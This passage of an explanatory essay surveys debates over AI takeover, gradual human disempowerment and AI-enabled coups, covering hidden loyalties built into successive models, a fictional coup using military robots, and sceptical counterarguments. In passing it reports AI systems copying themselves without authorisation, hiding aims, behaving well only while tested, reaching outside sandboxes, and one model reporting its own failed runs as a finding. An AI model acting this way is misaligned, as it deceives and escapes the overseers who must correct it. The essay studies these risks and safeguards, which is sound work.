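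AI systems have been obedient so far, but Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition would change them. The biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions that are enough for natural selection: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI systems seem to meet all three, because companies build many kinds, base new ones on old ones, and imitate those that succeed.

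Hendrycks calls an AI system selfish if it behaves in ways that spread it at other people's expense, regardless of intent. Suppose one company tells its AI agents never to break the law, and a rival tells its agents not to get caught breaking it. The rival's agents have more options and may earn more. If such agents start as 1% of the total and companies copy them 10% more often than law-abiding agents in each round, they will be the majority after 50 rounds. Software could go through 50 generations in very little time, compared with more than a thousand years for people.

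Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows, because the conditions don't specify who does the selecting. Dog breeders have produced meek, obedient animals by stopping aggressive ones from reproducing, and people likewise decide which AI systems to copy. In the example above, customers and regulators could turn the lawbreaking agent's 10% advantage into a disadvantage if they dropped every agent they caught breaking the law. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers and regulators punish accidents. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI has far more uses than aircraft and that engineers understand it less well. They add that "domesticated" doesn't mean safe, since an army could breed AI systems to kill.

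*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) agrees with them. It argues that selection for usefulness makes AI submissive, even sycophantic, and that the main danger is chatbots that confirm people's unrealistic beliefs.

The weak point in the comparison with dogs is that breeders can select only for what they can see. Hendrycks notes that people can also adopt a product because it merely appears useful, and the o3 experiments described earlier suggest that training can favour whatever pleases the grader. Boudry and Friederich answer that a machine which hides its selfish aims must already have them, so deception can't explain how natural selection produced those aims. They are right, but they acknowledge that this would be little comfort to anyone such a machine had harmed.

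The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels are more worried. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* reports their argument that any imperfect control over AI reproduction will favour systems that escape it, just as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. They also think the analogy with farm animals is flawed, because breeding cows for milk does not make them better at outwitting farmers, but selecting AI systems for intelligence might.

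In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry agreed that AI systems competing and reproducing beyond human control would be dangerous, but thought this was further off than Müller, Steels and Szathmáry suggest. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), the three researchers answered that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit prompting, and in another experiment did so without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in the host computers. They conceded that this is not yet evolution, which would require the copies to vary, survive and compete over many generations without people shutting them down.

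This dispute matters less for gradual disempowerment than for a takeover, because a perfectly docile machine that works for 2 dollars an hour lowers wages as much as a selfish one. If Boudry and Friederich's reply is right, it removes one reason to expect a takeover but doesn't change the arguments about wages and taxes.

### When influence counts as lost

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines being in control as being able to set achievable goals and reliably reach them, where the result would not have happened anyway. Nobody controls the sunrise, for example, because it would happen whatever people did. This definition is a better test of whether people have lost control than dependence alone, since people already depend on systems they don't understand, from pension funds to air traffic control.

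They list four requirements for being in control. Whoever is in control must be able to choose goals and change them later. They need a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and acting on it. They must have enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, and the people and machines they rely on must work toward roughly the same goals. Humanity met these requirements when scientists noticed that the ozone layer was thinning, governments agreed to ban the chemicals responsible, and the layer began to recover.

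The definition helps with relative disempowerment, where people are comfortable and it's hard to say what they have lost. If machines would keep them equally rich whatever they wanted, their wealth, like the sunrise and unlike the ozone ban, doesn't depend on their choices. Whether they still have power depends on whether they could decide on something else, such as fewer data centres and more farmland, and get it.

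Chin and colleagues argue that control is always relative to who has it and at what level. A driver who lets a machine choose the route still chooses the destination. The owners of an AI company may be in control while most of its customers are not. People can also lose control without any machine gaining it, for example when AI-generated fake evidence overwhelms a court.

Delegation that goes wrong can still be reversible. Klarna, a payments company, reported that an AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. Service quality then fell, particularly in unusual cases, and the company committed to rehiring staff. It had lost some control over its customer service but not over the company, because managers noticed the problem and could still find people to hire. If nobody had trained for the job for a generation, they might not have found anyone.

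### Owners, voters and AI representatives

If people own the machines, low wages may not matter much, since they could live on the profits. Kulveit and colleagues allow for this but doubt that ownership would preserve power for long. They cite the researcher Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which held most of the wealth at the start of the Industrial Revolution and lost power to entrepreneurs. To keep control, owners would have to understand their companies well enough to direct them, and they would need a state willing to enforce their property rights. The aristocrats stayed rich for a long time, so the example is better evidence that owners would lose power than that they would lose a comfortable life. Most people now own too little capital to live on, so somebody would have to give them a share while they still had the leverage to ask for one.

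People do not need wages to vote. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, responds to the fear of disempowerment by arguing that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) calls it "simply delusional" to expect today's democracies to check the power of technology companies and their AI, because democratic oversight of private wealth has not reversed the inequality that wealth produces. That is too strong, since a democracy that has failed to reverse inequality may still have some power to regulate. But the right to vote does not meet all of Chin and colleagues' requirements. Voters can choose a goal and still fail to reach it if officials can't change the systems needed to carry it out.

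*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) suggests that aligned AI systems could speak for people when lawmaking affects them but they lack the capacity to follow it. This could reflect their interests better than an occasional election does. Kulveit and colleagues also list AI delegates among their possible remedies. A loyal delegate would solve the problem of speed and complexity, but not necessarily the problem of leverage, because even an excellent negotiator gets little for a client who has nothing to offer or withhold. People would also need to keep forming their own views, or the delegate would end up choosing their goals as well as pursuing them.

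Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario leaves out conflict. In Jedlička's reading, Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse, and the society they describe moves towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Real people react to what they expect, as when customers who believe a bank will fail rush to withdraw their money. The mere prospect of powerful AI could set off political movements, bans or upheaval long before machines had replaced most workers. Jedlička calls such a break a "social singularity".

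This is a fair criticism of any forecast that only extends present trends. It is less fair to Kulveit and colleagues' discussion of shifted burdens, which explains how attempts to resist could backfire. Conflict also doesn't always favour the public, since a frightened government might automate its police faster. Resistance would probably work best early on, while employers still need workers and governments still need workers' taxes, but that is also when AI is likely to look most successful.

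## The view that a few people could use AI to rule everyone else

Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss of power that nobody plans. But if institutions can run without people, someone could also take power on purpose, because rulers would no longer need people who might refuse to help. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. They needed the KGB's elite Alfa unit to storm the Russian parliament, where their opponents were holding out. The unit refused, and the coup collapsed within three days.

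Suppose a plot needs ten officers, and each has an 80% chance of going along with it. If they decided independently, all ten would agree only about 11% of the time. In practice, each officer also tries to guess what the others will do, since few want to be on the losing side. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, points out that soldiers in mature democracies stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. This is one reason coups are rare there.

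The report argues that advanced AI could remove this check. It considers systems that surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking, as well as robots that can replace soldiers. Such robots still don't exist, though AI has advanced a good deal since the report came out in April 2025.

The argument closely resembles the one about AI takeover. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains that in both cases people build superhuman AI and it seizes power, either for itself or for a small group that controls it. Solving alignment would therefore not remove the danger, and might even help plotters by making their AI more obedient.

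### Loyalty, secrecy and exclusive access

Leaders have to win over human staff and keep their support, but an AI workforce would follow whatever its makers trained it to follow, which could be the law or one person's orders. Forethought does not expect AI systems to be loyal to one person by default, because armies and governments would face pressure to buy systems that obey the law, but it worries more about unclear cases.

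In one of its scenarios, an army under threat from a rival power hurriedly buys robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state. Nobody specifies which comes first, so in some situations the robots follow illegal orders. The head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, so requiring the robots to obey that person would look normal. A better rule is also hard to write, because courts and ministers may disagree about what is legal in a constitutional crisis, and an army would have little use for a machine that refused every doubtful order.

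Some AI systems might have a hidden loyalty, doing their jobs and passing their tests while secretly serving someone else. Forethought thinks this person would most likely be a leader of an AI company. Once AI systems did most of the company's research, the chief executive could tell them to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation, which would build it into the one after that. An army might examine the fifth generation carefully without learning what had happened in the first.

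This would have been hard to do in April 2025. Researchers had trained models to hide their aims, but the deception was basic and easy to discover, and the training took so much technical work that colleagues would probably have noticed. AI systems already write most of the code at the leading companies, and as they take over more of the work, fewer people will be able to notice. Deception and detection may both improve, and we don't know which will improve faster. An outside auditor might fail simply because the company has better AI.

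A small group could also gain an advantage if it alone could use the strongest AI systems, even before any army or ministry had automated. Forethought estimates that by 2030 one AI company might be able to run 1 to 10 billion copies of a system as capable as a person, each working about five times as many hours as a person does. That would equal the labour of at least 5 billion people. The estimate assumes that AI will use computing power as efficiently as the human brain. If each copy needed a thousand times as much computing power, the company could run only 1 to 10 million, which would still be a very large workforce for one person to direct.

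Some of this concentration could come from sensible precautions. A company whose AI system can break into most computers has good reason not to sell it to the public, and may keep it from most employees too. Its chief executive might still demand unrestricted access, and a head of state could do the same, citing national security.

Forethought combines these dangers in a story about Project Prometheus, a fictional American programme that in 2030 brings all advanced AI development under one director, Nathan Reeves. Reeves replaces the researchers with AI systems that answer only to the director. Fearing that the Pentagon will misuse the technology, Reeves then has a hidden loyalty built into all later systems, including the army's drones and tanks. When the president escalates a conflict with a foreign power, Reeves orders combat robots to surround the White House.

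Reeves acts out of fear and doesn't seem to plan a coup from the start, which makes the story more believable. But the coup requires a single national project, no rival with comparable AI, security tests that find nothing, and an army that is already widely automated. If any of these conditions didn't hold, the coup might fail.

### Military force

Forethought describes four ways to stage a coup with military AI, and three depend on an army that already uses many fully autonomous weapons. The weapons might openly obey one leader because the army designed its chain of command badly. They might secretly obey someone outside the chain of command, or an attacker with far better hacking tools might take control of them. In the fourth, a group with exclusive access to advanced AI builds its own force in secret, without human workers who could raise the alarm.

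Plotters would not need to control every weapon. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. An army that was only partly automated could therefore still be vulnerable. Its human soldiers might fight back or refuse to cooperate, but this would matter only if they were strong enough to stand up to the machines.

Armies have good reasons to be cautious about weapons they can't fully control, but Forethought expects competition between countries to reduce that caution. This seems plausible in wartime. It is less clear that armies would hand over so much control in peacetime, when generals also have an interest in keeping their own authority.

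### Erosion from within

Elected leaders can also weaken the limits on their power gradually, without using soldiers. Suppose a president tells a tax agency with 5,000 inspectors to audit the opposition's donors. Some inspectors refuse, some work slowly and one tells a newspaper, so the president backs down. If AI agents did the inspectors' jobs, the same order could take effect within hours, and only the few people able to read the agents' instructions would know about it.

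The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein has made a similar argument about the US presidency. According to the theory of the "unitary executive", the Constitution gives the president control over the whole executive branch. But no president can supervise around two million civilian employees, so officials keep a good deal of discretion. Rozenshtein argues that AI could make the theory true in practice by allowing the White House to direct decisions throughout the government. Part of this would be lawful, and some voters would welcome it, since they elect the president and not the officials. But officials can also use their discretion to resist illegal orders.

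Forethought adds that loyal AI systems could help a leader with surveillance, censorship and propaganda, and could search the constitution for weaknesses to exploit. Governments have long used these methods without AI, but with AI they would need far fewer people. In George Orwell's novel *1984*, agents of the state watch citizens through their television screens. If one agent could follow 20 screens, watching a million people day and night in three shifts would take 150,000 agents, while AI could do the same work with hardly any.

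AI could also strengthen citizens against their rulers. Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, describes a hopeful scenario in which people use AI agents to check politicians' claims against the evidence and their past statements. Most voters currently lack the time and expertise to do this themselves. Page also describes a bad scenario somewhat like *1984*, and doesn't argue that AI will protect democracy by itself. Better fact-checking would probably help most in countries where voters can still remove politicians they catch lying.

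### Concentration without a coup

Power is already very unequal, but no small group has most of it. Hadshar's 80,000 Hours profile *Extreme power concentration* reports that the three richest men in the world are together worth around $1 trillion and that almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. But more than two billion people live in electoral democracies, no country has more than 25% of world income, and every company has less than 1%.

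Hadshar thinks a small group could come to control the decisions that matter without breaking any law. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, she describes an America that still holds elections, where the candidate who offers voters the nicest material benefits wins. People go along with this because they are getting rich. Meanwhile, a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment, and shape what the public reads and believes.

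This would be hegemony in Gramsci's sense, since most people would consent to the arrangement and benefit from it. Hadshar's oligarchs know what they want and get it, whereas in the outcome that Kulveit and colleagues fear, perhaps nobody is in charge. According to Qureshi, who conducted the interview, Hadshar regards these gradual changes as a serious danger alongside military coups, partly because existing checks and balances were designed for human speed. A two-year parliamentary inquiry is of little use if the company it is investigating has completely changed its business after two months.

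It would be hard to say when such a country had stopped being a democracy, because rich people already influence elections and own newspapers, and voters have always cared about their incomes. A reasonable test, in line with Chin and colleagues' account of control, is whether the public could still get a policy that the oligarchs strongly opposed. If voters could break up the largest AI company, for instance, they would have more power than they have in Hadshar's scenario.

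### How likely is it?

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) puts the chance that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%. The figure assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. A writer using the name nonplus published the estimates on 26 November 2026, and they also appeared in Forethought's newsletter.

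The estimate is lower for readers who doubt either assumption. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance of superintelligence this century and, if it comes, a 50% chance that people solve alignment. The chance of both is then 40%, and 23% of that is about 9%. This figure leaves out coups with misaligned AI, which Forethought thinks might succeed for a while before the AI took power for itself. It also leaves out rule by a larger elite, such as an oligarchy of 200 people, though that might be little different for everyone else.

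More than half of the 23% involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI and a democratic head of government who allies with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only company leaders add up to about 8%, or roughly a third of the total. The main reason these are less likely is that a government can notice when a company is gaining too much power and step in, whereas a president already commands the army and the police.

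Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, gives a reason why governments might be unable to stop a company. If AI progress became very fast, a few months' lead could become a huge difference in capability. The police and the army might then depend on one company's AI to protect them from everyone else's, or the company might keep its best systems to itself and develop weapons that threatened the US military. Whether a company could get that far ahead is a separate question. One reader, Linch, replied that the government would more likely take over the AI companies partly or completely. The president's staff might then decide whom the AI should obey, and the danger would again come from the head of government.

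The percentages are mostly guesses. nonplus says that the ranges are wide and that the figures combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Estimating each route separately can expose a guess that doesn't fit with the others, but nobody can check the method against past cases because no small group has ever taken control of the whole world. The estimates are more useful for comparing routes than for measuring the total risk, and even the comparison could change if governments were slow to notice what companies were doing.

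A much larger group of experts was also worried, though about a broader risk. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The experts rated 24 risks over three rounds, each judging the severity of risks within their own expertise.

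Power centralisation ranked fourth by severity, with an average of 3.47 on a scale from 1 to 5. The three risks above it all scored 3.49, so the order of the top four means very little. The experts estimated an 18% chance of catastrophic harm from power centralisation by late 2030 if companies and governments carried on as they were, with a margin of error from about 12% to 25%. With practical and affordable countermeasures, the estimate fell to 11%. When all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, 23.5% included power centralisation, second to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

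The 18% and the 23% are answers to different questions. Saeri and colleagues define power centralisation to include unfair distribution of benefits and growing inequality as well as political control. Catastrophic harm could mean the worldwide collapse of democracy, more than a million deaths or financial losses above $100 billion. An expert who expected a monopoly to cost its customers more than $100 billion could therefore have given the same answer as one who expected a dictatorship. The study is good evidence that many experts take concentrated power seriously, but it is little help in estimating how likely a coup is.

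### Why such rule could last

Dictators usually have most to fear from the people around them, such as generals and security chiefs, who have the means to remove them. Someone who seized power with AI might need human allies at first. Forethought points out that they could later replace even their closest allies with loyal AI systems, and would then no longer need to bargain with anyone.

The public would lose leverage too. A strike at a power station works because it can cut off electricity, but it would achieve nothing if machines could run the station. Replacing the workers would require robots that could do nearly all physical work at a reasonable price. Forethought cites a rough estimate that humanoid robots cost $18 an hour to operate and that mass production could bring this below $1. The price matters only once robots can do the work well enough, so electricians and lorry drivers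 might keep some power to resist for years after office workers had lost theirs.

Succession has often changed dictatorships. Nikita Khrushchev, for example, served under Stalin for decades but denounced Stalin's crimes three years after Stalin died. An AI system trained to pursue a ruler's aims could in principle be copied exactly, and older copies could check newer ones for changes. Forethought thinks coup leaders might use such systems to pursue their goals far into the future, perhaps indefinitely. Lock-in could therefore become possible even though every human ruler dies.

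Foreign rivals might not be able to defeat the regime either, if the coup took place in the country with the best AI. Davidson and colleagues suggest the best strategy for someone who wanted to rule the world might be to take over the United States, or whichever country leads in AI, and expand from there. They also think one person ruling the world might be even worse than an AI takeover.

The ruler, however, would need to be sure that nobody had secretly made the AI loyal to someone else and that it had no aims of its own. A ruler who couldn't read or write its code would depend on the people or machines that could. If as many as 25 people shared control, they might also fall out with one another. Permanent rule would therefore require more than a successful coup, and Forethought's claim that such rule could last indefinitely is much less certain than its claim that AI would make coups easier.

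### Safeguards

Forethought believes that countermeasures could reduce the risk to very low levels if work on them starts early. Its proposals include rules about how people may use AI. Companies would train their models to obey the law and to refuse to help with coups or build hidden loyalties into other systems. Governments would not use AI for partisan purposes, and no single person would direct enough military AI to stage a coup.

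Cotra also wants a law requiring companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. But a leader may control the courts, change the law or use AI to write a convincing legal excuse, so a model would sometimes have to refuse an order that its commander insisted was legal. This raises the fear of AI takeover, because a model that can overrule its commander for good reasons might also do so for bad ones. Forethought admits that people may not trust AI with such decisions.

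Independent auditors could look for hidden loyalties by examining a model, its training data and its training code. They would have to start with the company's internal systems, since checking only the finished product might be too late. The success of an audit depends on how much access the company allows and how good the auditors' tools are. A model that recognises a test, as Claude Mythos 5.2 often seems to, can also behave well until the test is over.

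Wider access to powerful AI would make it harder for one group to get far ahead of everyone else. Hadshar suggests giving several branches of government the best systems, so that a parliament or a court could keep up with a president. Cotra would go further and require companies to sell any model they use internally. This would give the public much better protection against a secret lead, but it would also give criminals and hostile states the same tools. Access to the same model also wouldn't make people equal, because a court that could afford 1,000 copies would still be much weaker than a company running ten million.

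Governments could also buy AI for important jobs from several suppliers. If three companies each provided a third of an army's robots, a hidden loyalty in one company's products would leave two-thirds of the robots unaffected. The benefit disappears if all three companies build on the same model or share the same security flaw. There may also be too few suppliers, because the industry is so concentrated. Cotra warns that keeping several AI companies evenly matched would be difficult and could make AI takeover more likely, because companies in a close race have less time to make their systems safe.

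A powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards before attempting a coup. Forethought replies that one person can't remove all of them alone, and that some leaders would consider seizing power only if they saw a clear opportunity. It also argues that even powerful people should want strong protections while they don't know who will end up with the most power. This is probably the best reason to expect cooperation, but it applies only for a limited time, because a leader who is already well ahead has much less to fear from a rival's coup.

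## The view that AI will not bring dominance

People who fear an AI takeover, a gradual loss of influence or an AI-enabled coup all expect very capable machines to give someone or something control over everyone else. Sceptics doubt this for different reasons. Some think institutions will limit how fast AI gains influence. Others think a rational AI would usually do better by making deals with people than by fighting them. Still others point out that superior technology seldom decides wars.

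Most of these sceptics accept that AI will become very capable but reject other parts of the catastrophe scenarios. Sienicki and Sienicki divide a typical catastrophe into stages: an AI system starts to do harm, the harm spreads, attempts to stop it fail, and people can't recover. A sceptic who rules out one essential stage has rebutted that scenario, but other scenarios might not need that stage.

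### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the best-known sceptical account in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control, that its largest effects will take decades, and that governments should treat it like other powerful general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the internet, which they also count as normal. They reject the picture of AI as a separate species and consider "superintelligence", as people usually describe it, incoherent.

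Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI enters society in steps, each of which can happen only so fast. Researchers improve a model, companies turn it into products, users learn what it is good for, and organisations and laws change to make room for it. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) gives the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although the disadvantages of not replacing it are plain. They also stress that AI does good or harm only once somebody deploys it, which gives people many chances to intervene.

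Drug development shows how such limits work. Suppose it takes four years to find a drug and eight years to test it. An AI system that found drugs instantly would cut the total from twelve years to eight, and a more intelligent system would not shorten it further. The same applies to weapons, since an army still has to build a new design, test it and train people to use it. A guest on a Council on Foreign Relations podcast similarly said that armies, governments and companies need more than the best model on a server.

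Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. Early humans had brains similar to ours but were not much more powerful than other apes until they accumulated tools and knowledge. Brilliant individuals do not necessarily become powerful either. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor. Narayanan repeated the argument on The Ezra Klein Show in *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026).

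Trevithick's country, Britain, did better than he did. Its many capable engineers helped it build an empire. A company running millions of copies of an AI system would be more like Britain than like Trevithick, so the distinction between intelligence and power is less reassuring when intelligence is cheap and plentiful.

On this view, a capable system would not get the access it needs for a takeover, because people decide which accounts, machines and weapons it can use. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control AI this way without solving alignment, and that doing so doesn't seem particularly hard. In the sandbox tests described earlier, even Claude Mythos 5.2 sometimes reached outside its sandbox, which gives some reason for caution. The limits would have to be well built, and people would have to keep them in place under commercial pressure.

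The thesis answers the other two fears, gradual disempowerment and a coup, less well. Gradual disempowerment happens through deployment, so slow institutions would delay it but might not prevent it. A coup might depend on the people who are supposed to control deployment, such as a president who orders the army to buy robots quickly.

The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the dispute depends entirely on whether AI will eventually do everything a person can do, including managing other AIs. That is too simple, because some limits on AI don't depend on its ability. A drug trial has to wait to see whether patients recover, and a law can require a human judge. But many delays come from human work, such as a regulator reading an application or a manager reorganising a department. If AI could do that work, and people let it, institutions would slow AI down much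 less.

### Fast progress, small economic effects

Scepticism about the pace of AI progress has fared badly. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts from the previous 18 months or so with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, were among those who underestimated AI most. AI experts did better but were also too cautious, while the heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic.

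| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
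| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | Median AI researcher, asked in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

AI progress has not stalled, so a predicted stall is no longer a reason to expect AI to be harmless. Narayanan and Kapoor made a different argument in 2025. They wrote that AI would affect society slowly even if its capabilities kept advancing rapidly, and that a new breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of their view. Todd's review partly supports them, because AI has not yet had large effects on economic output or employment, which is what most forecasters expected.

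Still, this theory is hard to test in a laboratory because it is compatible with any laboratory result, so the figures on use matter more. The last two rows of the table measure deployment, which was also faster than forecasters expected. But the sums remain small, as $100 billion is less than a thousandth of what the world produces in a year.

Tests on real work help to explain the gap. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave AI models tasks that people at the research group Epoch AI do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results as they would grade a colleague's. The best models scored 65% on average, where 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand over the task. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about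 the models it was studying.

Epoch published results for newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees, even though two of them led Epoch's index of AI capabilities. High benchmark scores evidently don't mean a model can do a researcher's job.

These results support the sceptics for now, but they also suggest a different reason for AI's small economic effects. Narayanan and Kapoor mainly blame slow institutions, whereas Hong and colleagues point to AI work that isn't yet good enough. Suppose a task takes an employee an hour, and checking and correcting an AI draft takes 40 minutes, so the draft saves 20 minutes. Once a modest improvement in quality makes the drafts good enough to use unchecked, each saves the full hour, three times as much.

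Hong and colleagues therefore expect much larger economic effects as models reach the required standard on more tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 already usually gets basic charts right at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates making them. A hospital or a ministry would probably move more slowly than a small research group. But if the poor quality of its work is holding AI back more than slow institutions are, society may have less time to adapt than Narayanan and Kapoor think.

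Some proponents of this view have adjusted their emphasis. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and say that institutions need serious reforms. They also want society to become more resilient (better able to absorb harm and recover from it), so that safety doesn't rest on alignment alone. Their position is much less reassuring than a prediction that existing institutions will cope.

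Narayanan and Kapoor take recursive self-improvement, the process that would drive an intelligence explosion, more seriously than any other exception to their view. In 2025 they argued that it would not produce superintelligence, because a system can't remove outside obstacles by redesigning itself, but they admitted that their thesis was more likely to be wrong if self-improvement arrived. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan still defends the framework "unless and until" there is such a break with the past. Kapoor and colleagues have asked leading AI agents to carry out open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. That result may not hold for long, given how much of the leading companies' code AI already writes.

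Narayanan and Kapoor made another testable prediction, that AI would not forecast events such as elections meaningfully better than trained people, particularly teams. Much of what happens in politics is unpredictable, and they think good forecasters already come close to the limit of what can be predicted. If so, no machine could gain the kind of advantage over its opponents that computers have in chess.

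AI forecasters have since roughly caught up with human professionals. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025 the gap had been 20 points. Alexander (2026) goes further in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, saying that AI forecasters equal or beat the best people on traditional questions, though it isn't clear how well they do on others, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Matching human forecasters is compatible with the prediction, and the next year or two should show whether the bots stop near the human level or pass it.

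The two also predicted that AI would be no better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. This is harder to check, because a person who gives money to charity after talking to an AI may be glad they did, and so may not have acted against their interests.

### Would AI rather trade than fight?

Some sceptics accept that AI systems may become powerful and have goals that conflict with ours, but deny that these systems would try to subdue us. They argue from evolutionary biology and game theory. Species and human groups with conflicting goals often settle into arrangements that are far from catastrophic:

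- They may cooperate. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves walk among their young, probably because the wolves keep other predators away and find it easier to catch rodents near the monkeys. People could wipe out honeybees but protect them because they pollinate crops.
- They may avoid each other. Swimmers stay away from jellyfish, and rival companies often look for new markets when a price war would ruin both.
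- The stronger side may take no interest in the weaker one. People hardly ever think about plankton.

Fighting harms even the stronger side, because the weaker side hits back. An AI system that needed electricity might therefore lose less by building new power stations, or sharing ours, than by seizing all of ours. This reasoning contradicts the takeover argument's claim that a misaligned agent able to disempower people would usually have good reason to do so.

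Suppose an AI system and humanity both want resources worth 100. If they fight, the AI has a 60% chance of taking everything, and the war leaves each side 30 worse off whoever wins. On average, the AI would end up with 60 − 30 = 30 and humanity with 40 − 30 = 10. Both would do better with an even split of 50 each, so the argument works in this case.

Now suppose the AI has become so capable that it would win 99% of the time, and fighting would reduce its payoff by 1. It can expect 98 out of 100 from fighting. Peace is still possible, but the AI has no selfish reason to accept a deal that leaves humanity with more than 2.

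Defenders of the argument reply that greater ability makes cooperation and avoidance easier, as well as war. An AI that could easily defeat us might also easily get its energy elsewhere. That is true, so we can't tell from ability alone which option an AI would choose. But we also can't assume that peaceful outcomes would be as common as they are in nature. Most species that people ignore don't compete with them for much. People were also indifferent to many rainforest animals, and destroyed them by clearing the land they lived on. An AI that wanted land and energy might treat us the same way.

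The argument for cooperation also assumes humans would have something to offer AI. People value bees because replacing their work would be costly, but an AI system that can do human work for 2 dollars an hour has little reason to pay people much for it. Some writers hope legal rights for AI systems could make trade dependable, but contracts are less useful to people who have nothing AI systems want.

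Even if the argument succeeds, it may not rule out domination. Its defenders consider a peaceful outcome in which AI domesticates people, much as people keep cats, and we might live more comfortably as a result. As in Minsky's joke about pets, AI would be our owner, and it would dominate us in Pettit's sense even if it treated us well.

The case for expecting peace therefore depends more on slow growth than the case about institutions does. The case for peace is fairly persuasive while AI systems need human workers and people could do them serious damage. It weakens as the gap in ability widens, unless the systems care about people for their own sake.

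### Technology and limited wars

Other sceptics doubt that a lead in AI would let a country dominate the world. Most wars are limited, meaning each side commits only some of its resources to a particular political aim. The United States fought in Afghanistan with far better weapons than the Taliban and an economy more than a thousand times as large as Afghanistan's. It spent around $2.3 trillion over twenty years, and when it left in 2021 the Taliban returned to power. It might have achieved more by using everything it had, but that would have caused enormous suffering and political damage.

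If future wars are mostly like this, a technical lead would not give a country a decisive strategic advantage. Military victory alone would not make it a hegemon either, because it would also need a strong economy and other states willing to follow it. A country that tried to dominate through AI might frighten its rivals into joining forces against it. These sceptics add that preparing for a total war could help bring one about, because other countries would see the preparations as a threat.

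The argument is a useful correction to the idea that whoever builds the best AI automatically rules everyone else, but it relies on limits that AI could weaken. Wars become unpopular when soldiers die and taxes rise. An army of cheap robots would reduce both problems, and a country whose economy grew much faster with AI could afford to fight for longer. Automated surveillance might also make it harder for insurgents to hide among the population as the Taliban did. Superior weapons did not make up for limited political will in Afghanistan, but that is weaker evidence about a war in which the stronger side hardly needs its citizens' support.

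The sceptics concede that technology matters much more in a total war, when a state believes its survival is at stake. Great powers might see a race for superintelligence as a matter of survival. An AI system trying to avoid shutdown might also have no reason to limit its effort, since it would have no voters to satisfy or soldiers to bring home.

We also can't infer much about coups from limited wars. Plotters need to control a capital and keep other forces from intervening, which can be much easier than occupying a hostile country. A successful coup would also remove one of the main reasons wars stay limited, because the new rulers would not have to answer to voters.

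## One controlling authority or many AI systems in balance

People who worry about AI dominance disagree about how to prevent it. Some fear a world with many powerful AI systems and want one authority, human or artificial, that nobody can challenge, because they think nothing weaker could stop every dangerous project. Others fear an authority like that and want many AI systems of comparable strength, so that none can rule the rest.

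### The case for one authority

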